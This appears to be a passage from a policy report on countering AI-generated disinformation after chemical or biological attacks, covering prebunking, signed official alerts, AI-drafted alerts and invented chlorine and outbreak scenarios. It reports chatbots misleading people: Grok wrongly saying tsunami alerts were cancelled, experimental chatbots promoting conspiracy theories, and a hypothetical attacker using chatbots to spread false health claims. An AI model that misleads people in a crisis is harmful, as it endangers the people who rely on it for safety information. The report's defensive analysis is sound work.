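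In Washington in November 2024, a network of cities that prepare for terrorism held Exercise Mercury, which dealt with communication after a CBRN attack. Pearce combines its lessons with published research in a set of checklists. Cities can use them to check, for example, whether they have prepared messages, tested them on different audiences, and set up a way to monitor and answer misinformation. The exercise's participants were CBRN specialists, so their reactions are a poor guide to how frightened members of the public would respond.

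Exercises that include members of the public reveal other problems, which planners can then fix before a real incident. Pearce describes a German decontamination exercise that included people with visual, hearing, physical and medical impairments. The organisers had provided instructions in Braille, which some of the blind participants could not read. One participant asked how anyone would get a guide dog through the shower.

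Exercises cannot measure whether people would believe disinformation in a real emergency, because participants know that no chemical is present, that the false messages are scripted, and that somebody in charge will stop the exercise if it goes wrong. The scriptwriters also decide how the imaginary public behaves. In *Scenario Narrative 3*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote to start discussions, extremists post deepfake videos of doctors treating radiation victims after a bombing in Denver. The script has residents panic and block the roads, while people who fear exposure overload the hospitals. Specialists find no radiation, but the protective suits they wear while testing for it make the rumours worse.

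The detail about the suits is realistic, since protective clothing also confused people in Salisbury. The citywide panic is less realistic, because panic is rare in real disasters. The scenario is also optimistic about detection tools. Two days after the bombing, an AI program identifies the videos as fake with 99% certainty, but real tools are less reliable, as the fakes after the Bondi Beach shooting showed.

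In July 2026, Oh, Kolla and colleagues proposed in *AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios* that the US Department of Homeland Security list the falsehoods most likely to disrupt each of 16 critical sectors, such as health care and emergency services, and update the lists every year. Each emergency plan would name someone responsible for monitoring and correcting false claims. Officials could use the lists to begin preparing fact-based prebunks, and later check the forecasts against the rumours that appeared in real emergencies. The memo's clearest evidence of deaths comes from early 2020, when about 800 people reportedly died after drinking methanol as a supposed cure for Covid-19. Generative AI was not yet widely available then, so the case for such planning does not depend on AI.

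### Proving that a message is official

On 29 July 2025, tsunami alerts reached phones around the Pacific. AI-generated videos of giant waves soon drew millions of views, and Grok wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, uses the episode to argue for six changes:

- prebunk common fakes before the season in which they usually appear
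- switch social media feeds to a crisis mode that puts official alerts first
- show where images and videos came from
- stop paying users for unverified posts that spread quickly during a crisis
- send the fastest-spreading posts to fact-checkers first, and notify people who have already seen a false one
- announce the all-clear as deliberately as the original warning

Timing prebunking to the season makes sense for hurricanes and flu, because people would have less time to forget the lesson, but chemical attacks have no season. Beaty also hopes that audiences will learn the signs of AI-generated content, but these signs change as the tools improve. Advice on where to find official information will stay useful for longer.

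Beaty wants agencies to sign their messages digitally, as do Oh and colleagues. An agency's software uses a secret key to give each message a signature that fits only that message. Anyone's phone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes a word of the text or replaces the voice in a video, the check fails. An open standard called C2PA already lets cameras and editing software attach signed records of this kind to images and videos.

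Oh and colleagues propose that platforms recognise the signature, display a badge and show the message first to people in the affected area. They favour this over asking platforms to delete false posts, which would raise problems under American free speech law. A signature is also much harder to copy than a logo. The fake announcement attributed to Australia's police commissioner carried The Guardian's watermark, but its makers could not have produced a valid police signature.

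However, a missing signature does not prove that a message is fake. People accidentally remove signatures when they take a screenshot or record a video from a screen, and most genuine eyewitness footage has none. A false evacuation order texted by a family member can also be convincing without a badge. The public would have to learn what the badge means before an emergency, and neither proposal includes a test of whether people would notice if it were missing.

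The proposed system would operate only after the government had formally declared an emergency, which could take hours or days. It might therefore be running for most of an outbreak but not at the start of a chemical release. Agencies could avoid this delay by signing all their messages, even when there is no emergency, which would also make the badge familiar to the public.

A digital signature proves who sent a message, but the message can still be false. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly used the official alert system to warn phones across the state of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. A digital signature would have made the false alarm more convincing. Oh and colleagues also worry about deliberate misuse, and would allow only emergency and health agencies, not elected politicians, to sign alerts.

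### Alerts written by AI

Officials themselves have begun to use AI to communicate with the public. After Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate map, made with a chatbot, of where dangerous winds might strike. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency agencies do not let staff use generative AI, but that experts believe many do so anyway.

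Emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information that they assume people already know. The Sussex decontamination experiment suggests that people are less likely to follow instructions when such information is missing. A language model could turn a specialist's notes into clear instructions within seconds and translate them for people who do not speak the local language.

But a fluent message can hide a factual mistake, and the Alabama map looked good enough for an official to publish. After a chemical release, a similar error about wind direction could send people into the cloud. An agency can reduce this risk by using AI to draft standard messages before an emergency, when specialists have time to check them and test them on the public. During the emergency, officials would need to add only the place, the time and the action to take, which a second person could check in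 under a minute.

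## How far the results carry over to an attack with AI-generated disinformation

Nobody has prepared people for AI-generated disinformation and then tested them during a real or imaginary chemical or biological attack. Combining the results of separate trials gives a rough estimate of the benefit. A campaign of prebunking videos would help about 25 more people in every 1,000 to recognise a manipulation technique in a favourable case, and almost nobody in an unfavourable one. Official advice could achieve more if it arrives in time and people believe it is genuine. AI puts both at risk, and researchers have hardly tested whether people would believe the advice is genuine.

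### What a prebunking campaign might achieve

The effect of a campaign on a whole population depends on five factors:

population gain = share reached × share who watch × gain among them × share of the gain retained × share that carries over to the new falsehood

The table uses the lowest and highest suitable figures from the trials, and the gain is in recognising manipulation.

| Factor | Low case | High case |
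|---|---|---|
| Reached by the advert | 7.5% (Twitter trial) | 66% (American holiday travel adverts) |
| Watched enough of it | 12% (Instagram trial) | 18% (YouTube trial) |
| Gain among those who watched | 4 points (YouTube trial) | 21 points (Instagram trial) |
| Gain retained | 38% (climate text, after 29 days) | 100% (Instagram trial, after five months) |
| Carries over to the new falsehood | 12% (follow-up to the Kirk experiment) | 100% (assumed) |
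| Gain across the population | 0.0016 points | 2.5 points |

In a country of ten million people, the low case is about 160 people and the high case about 250,000.

Some of these figures are a poor guide to what would happen in an attack. Roozenbeek and colleagues got the 7.5% figure when they were trying to reach particular Twitter users, and a campaign for the general public should do better. Van der Linden and colleagues got the 21-point figure by comparing people who had chosen to watch the video with people who had not, so the true gain is probably smaller.

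The carry-over figure comes from a debunking experiment by Costello and colleagues, who estimated that 12% of the change in people's beliefs about Charlie Kirk's killing carried over to their beliefs about the Michigan church attack a month later. That estimate already includes a month of forgetting, so the low case counts some forgetting twice. Removing the separate factor for forgetting raises the low case only to about 430 people in ten million. The low case could also be zero, because people assigned to the debunking chatbot were no less likely than others to believe conspiracy theories about the Michigan attack.

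The biggest limit on the result is how few people watch the video. Multiplying the first two rows puts that share at under 1% in the low case and about 12% in the high case. If 64% of the people reached paid attention, the same share that took in Sweden's brochure, the high case would rise from 2.5 points to nearly 9. Making the video twice as effective would raise it only to 5. Planners would therefore gain more from giving the lesson where people cannot easily skip it, such as in schools and workplaces, than from improving the video.

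Even the high case only measures recognition, so the gain in safe behaviour would be smaller.

### Whether sharing would multiply the gain

A prebunk might also protect people who never see it, because each person who decides not to share a rumour spares others from seeing it. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated the size of this effect with a model fitted to about 10 million Twitter posts from the 2020 American election. The model works in steps of five minutes:

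expected posts in the next step = e^(α + β*v*)

Here *v* is how visible the topic is, α sets the background rate of posting, and β is how strongly visibility increases posting. Visibility rises with the combined follower count of everyone who has just posted, and fades as the topic ages. To simulate more careful sharing, the researchers reduced every poster's follower count, as if part of the audience had become immune.

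| Reduction in individual sharing | Reduction in total posts about the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 40% |

Small changes in sharing therefore produced larger changes in the total number of posts. But a prebunking campaign might not reduce sharing by even 5%. Suppose that 12% of people watch the video, as in the high case, and that it cuts their sharing of falsehoods by 6%, the same reduction that the accuracy adverts produced among Twitter users who saw them. Sharing across the population would fall by 0.7%. If the number of posts fell by three times as much, as in the first row of the table, there would be about 2% fewer posts.

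This is the soundest of the available models because it reproduces the size of real rumours, but it may not apply to an attack. Of 544 rumours, the researchers kept only the 454 that the model fitted. They warn that it would probably fail for a story with heavy news coverage, and a chemical attack would receive such coverage. They have not tested the predicted reductions in an experiment.

Other models ask how many people a campaign must prebunk before a rumour dies out. Rai, Sharma and Meena (2025), in *IPSR Model*, treat a rumour like an infection and prebunking like a weak vaccine that wears off. In one of their examples, each person who spreads the rumour recruits 2.5 others at first, and prebunked people are 90% less likely to become spreaders. The rumour shrinks from the start only if each spreader recruits fewer than one other person:

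2.5 × (1 − 0.9*P*) < 1

This requires *P*, the prebunked share of the population, to exceed two-thirds. The researchers chose these values for illustration and did not fit them to data. With the high-case figures (12% of people prebunked, each 6% less likely to share), each spreader would still recruit 2.48 others. A video campaign is therefore very unlikely to produce anything like herd immunity.

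### What official advice might achieve

In the Israeli trial by Bodas and colleagues, about 45% of participants rated their chance of going to hospital after an imaginary attack as high or very high. People who received official advice had 0.47 times the odds of giving a higher rating. Turning this into a percentage takes three steps:

1. A share of 45% means odds of 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82.
2. With advice, the odds become 0.82 × 0.47 = 0.38.
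3. Odds of 0.38 mean a share of 0.38 ÷ 1.38, or about 28%.

If only half the public received the advice, the overall figure would be midway between 45% and 28%, or about 36%. The same calculation works separately for the chemical and biological scenarios.

| Scenario | High intent in the trial | Odds ratio | If everyone receives advice | If half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three attacks | 45% | 0.47 | 28% | 36% |
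| Chemical | 47% | 0.36 | 25% | 36% |
| Biological | 47% | 0.49 | 31% | 39% |

These figures are only illustrative. Given the confidence interval for all three attacks, the figure if everyone receives advice could be anywhere from 23% to 33%. The odds ratio also adjusts for other differences between participants, and it describes movement along a five-point scale rather than across a single cutoff.

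The 45% is not a true baseline either, because 40% of participants had received the advice. If the odds ratio is right, the trial's overall result implies that about 53% of people without the advice and 35% of people with it had a high intention to go. The gap is about the same as before, but both figures are higher.

People also do not always do what they intend, so the calculation is a better guide to how much advice could reduce demand than to how many patients would arrive.

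Advice reaching half the public would lower the intention to go to hospital by about 9 points, while prebunking in the high case would raise recognition by 2.5 points. The comparison shows why delivery matters so much. An emergency alert can appear on nearly every phone in an area within minutes, whereas an advert has to compete for attention months before the emergency. The figures do not prove that advice works better, because the two outcomes are different and reaching half the public is an assumption.

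### How AI could change these estimates

AI could affect the speed, volume, and tailoring of disinformation, as well as its use in imitating officials and conversing with people. The evidence is much more direct for some of these effects than for others.

| Change | Closest evidence | Likely effect on preparation | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Spread of false articles and posts on Twitter | Weakens corrections; favours what people already know | Real posts, but from before generative AI was common |
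| Volume | Counts of AI fakes; number of claims in chatbot conversations | Weakens methods that answer one claim at a time | Indirect, because nobody varied the number of false messages in an emergency |
| Tailoring | Experiments on political persuasion | Probably weakens standard prebunks a little | Indirect, with conflicting results |
| Imitation of officials | Fakes after real attacks | Weakens official advice, perhaps severely | Very indirect, because nobody measured how people responded |
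| Conversation | Experiments with chatbots and warnings about them | Helps whoever uses it, honest or not | Real people and chatbots, but no emergency |

False stories spread quickly even without AI. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) tracked 37 popular false or misleading articles on Twitter and surveyed people on whether they believed them. On average, an article reached half of the users likely to believe it within three hours and 61% within six. True articles reached half of their likely believers within two hours, so accurate news is not always slower. The estimates assume that all of a user's followers eventually see what the user shares, and that belief depends only on political views.

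The researchers then simulated what would happen if Twitter made posts linking to the false articles 75% less visible. If Twitter acted at once, 68% fewer likely believers saw an article, but if it waited more than ten hours, the reduction was 25% or less. The first Community Note on an AI-generated picture or video typically takes more than 11 hours to appear. In the simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, removing every post about a falsehood after 30 minutes prevented 94% of the posts that would otherwise have been made, and removing them after four hours prevented 56%. Platforms could therefore do a lot to limit the spread of falsehoods on the day of an attack, but very little in the first 15 minutes.

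AI speeds up the making of a falsehood more clearly than its spread, but even that strengthens the case for approving alerts beforehand.

**Volume.** In the experiments by Costello and colleagues on promoting and refuting conspiracy theories, a conversation contained about 35 claims on average, of which about 12 or 13 were checkable and directly relevant to the theory. A fact-based prebunk might cover one of them. A technique-based prebunk could apply to more, but in the most direct test against AI-written falsehoods, it helped only on unfamiliar topics.

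Also, when there are more false stories, fact-checkers can deal with only a smaller share of them. In the Twitter simulations, removing posts helped much less when the platform acted on only a fifth of the rumours.

A falsehood tailored to its audience may look less like the example in a prebunk, so less of the lesson would carry over. If only half of the lesson carried over, the high case would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.25. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, but a large one seems unlikely, because in research on political persuasion tailoring mattered less than how researchers had trained and instructed the models.

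The rumour in the Israeli trial was crude. A convincing imitation of an official could undermine genuine advice even among people who don't believe the fake. Suppose half the public receives genuine advice, but a third of those people dismiss it because they have seen conflicting versions. The share inclined to go to hospital would be about 39%, compared with 36% if nobody dismissed the advice. If everyone who received it dismissed it, the share would return to 45%.

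This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because official advice can help only if people recognise it. A trial could fill the gap by showing participants a genuine instruction and a fake one that contradicts it, with and without a digital signature.

Chatbots that promoted a conspiracy theory in conversation changed people's belief in it about as much as chatbots that refuted it. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, but more among people whose chatbot had promoted the theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than among those whose chatbot had refuted it (0.37 points). The misled participants also became more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. During an outbreak, someone misled in this way might return to the same chatbot with their next question.

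A warning beforehand cut the effect of political chatbots by about 48%. If a warning worked equally well against a misleading chatbot during an attack, and half of the chatbot's users had read it, the average rise in false belief among all its users would shrink by about a quarter, from 13.6 points to 10.3.

Conversations with chatbots also take time. Those about the Trump and Kirk shootings lasted 6.9 minutes on average, nearly half of the most critical period after exposure to a toxic chemical. Chatbots therefore matter more in an outbreak than in the first minutes of a chemical attack, whether they give true or false information.

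### An invented chlorine release

Suppose an attack releases chlorine on the edge of a town of 100,000 people at 8 a.m. Most residents would be safest indoors. A few minutes later, a fake video of the local fire chief tells everyone to leave.

| Time | What happens | Preparation that could help |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | People notice the smell and start coughing | Pre-incident information they remember |
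| 8:05 | The fake order begins to spread | Knowing where genuine orders appear; prebunking they remember |
| 8:10 | Officials learn that the gas is toxic | A standard alert, approved in advance |
| 8:15 | The most critical period ends for the first people exposed | None that has not already started |
| 8:30 | Platforms begin to remove the fake | An agreement between officials and platforms |
| Afternoon | Residents wonder whether they need treatment | Advice on who should seek care; published corrections |

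In the Israeli trial, 24% of those who imagined a chemical attack in their home town said they would go somewhere far away. In this town of 100,000, the same share would be 24,000 people inclined to leave before seeing any fake. Prebunking would help about 2,500 residents recognise a manipulation technique in the high case, and about two in the low case. Even those residents might not stay indoors, because a calm and convincing fake may use none of the techniques they have learned to recognise.

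The most useful lesson to teach residents before an attack would combine pre-incident information with a narrow, fact-based prebunk. It could tell them to go indoors if they smell a chemical, unless told otherwise. It could also warn them that fake evacuation orders may circulate and name the channel where genuine ones will appear.

The alert at 8:10 matters most for people who remember none of this. Officials could send the alert before identifying the gas, because "go indoors, close the windows and wait for instructions" is reasonable first advice for most of the town. If the alert has to wait for a press conference, the fake instruction may be the only one many people see in the first half hour.

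By the afternoon, officials have time to reduce unnecessary hospital visits. The figures for the chemical scenario imply that about 47,000 residents would be inclined to go without advice, 36,000 if half the town received it, and 25,000 if everyone did. The real numbers would probably be much lower. In Tokyo, a far larger city, a little over 5,000 people without serious injuries sought help. But even a modest percentage reduction would matter to a town with one hospital.

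### An invented outbreak

Suppose an infection begins to spread through a region of a million people. A common drug works well if patients take it early. In the second week, an attacker starts using chatbots and fake accounts to tell parents that the drug harms children, and to tell older people that a food supplement works just as well.

Nearly every kind of preparation could take effect in time here. Rumours about harm from a new treatment are predictable, so the health agency could refute the most likely ones when it first recommends the drug. AI could draft the refutations in several languages within hours, though a specialist would have to check them. An advertising campaign could reach much of the region within a week or two, and the agency could repeat it before people forgot.

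Prebunking many people early may work better than spreading the effort over time. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) simulated people who receive true and false messages, pass some of them on and drop contacts they no longer believe. Prebunking 60% of them at the start protected beliefs better than prebunking three groups of 20% at different times. By the time the later groups were prebunked, many people had already made up their minds and stopped looking for information. The researchers call 60% "probably optimistic", and it is five times the share who watch the video in the high case.

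Platforms could help the agency time and target its messages. *Prebunking Design as a Defense Mechanism Against Misinformation Propagation on Social Networks* (2023) gives a method for calculating when to show each user the facts, so that users see them before the rumour and are interrupted as little as possible. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) covers how to choose which users to prebunk so that the rumour spreads least. A health agency could not use either method alone, because it does not know who follows whom.

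Brainard and Hunter (2020), in *Misinformation making a disease outbreak worse*, modelled how such efforts might affect the disease. Their 1,600 simulated people infect one another and share good and bad health advice, which affects how careful they are.

| Simulated influenza outbreak | Share of people infected |
|---|---|
| No advice circulating | 59% |
| Half of the circulating advice is bad | 83% |
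| The same, but 22.5% of people never believe or share bad advice | 60% |
| Bad advice reduced to 40% of the total | 59% |

A campaign would therefore not have to protect everyone to make a large difference. But the researchers set the strength of bad advice so that each patient would infect about 40% more people, so the model doesn't measure how much harm real rumours do. It also treats protected people as completely immune to bad advice, and prebunking falls well short of that. Even if every resident watched the video, recognition would rise by 21 points in the high case, and many residents would still believe some of the rumours.

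The last row of the table may be easier to achieve because it does not depend on prebunking alone. In the Twitter simulations, a 10% reduction in individual sharing cut posts about a falsehood by 26%. Posts fell by 53% when the platform also slowed the spread of a few rumours after two hours, removed some of them after four, and banned accounts that repeatedly spread falsehoods. An outbreak lasting weeks leaves time for all of these measures.

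Tailored rumours would still be hard to counter, because a parent and an older patient may need different answers. An official chatbot could answer each of them. The agency could offer it through family doctors, pharmacists and local organisations to reach people who distrust the government.
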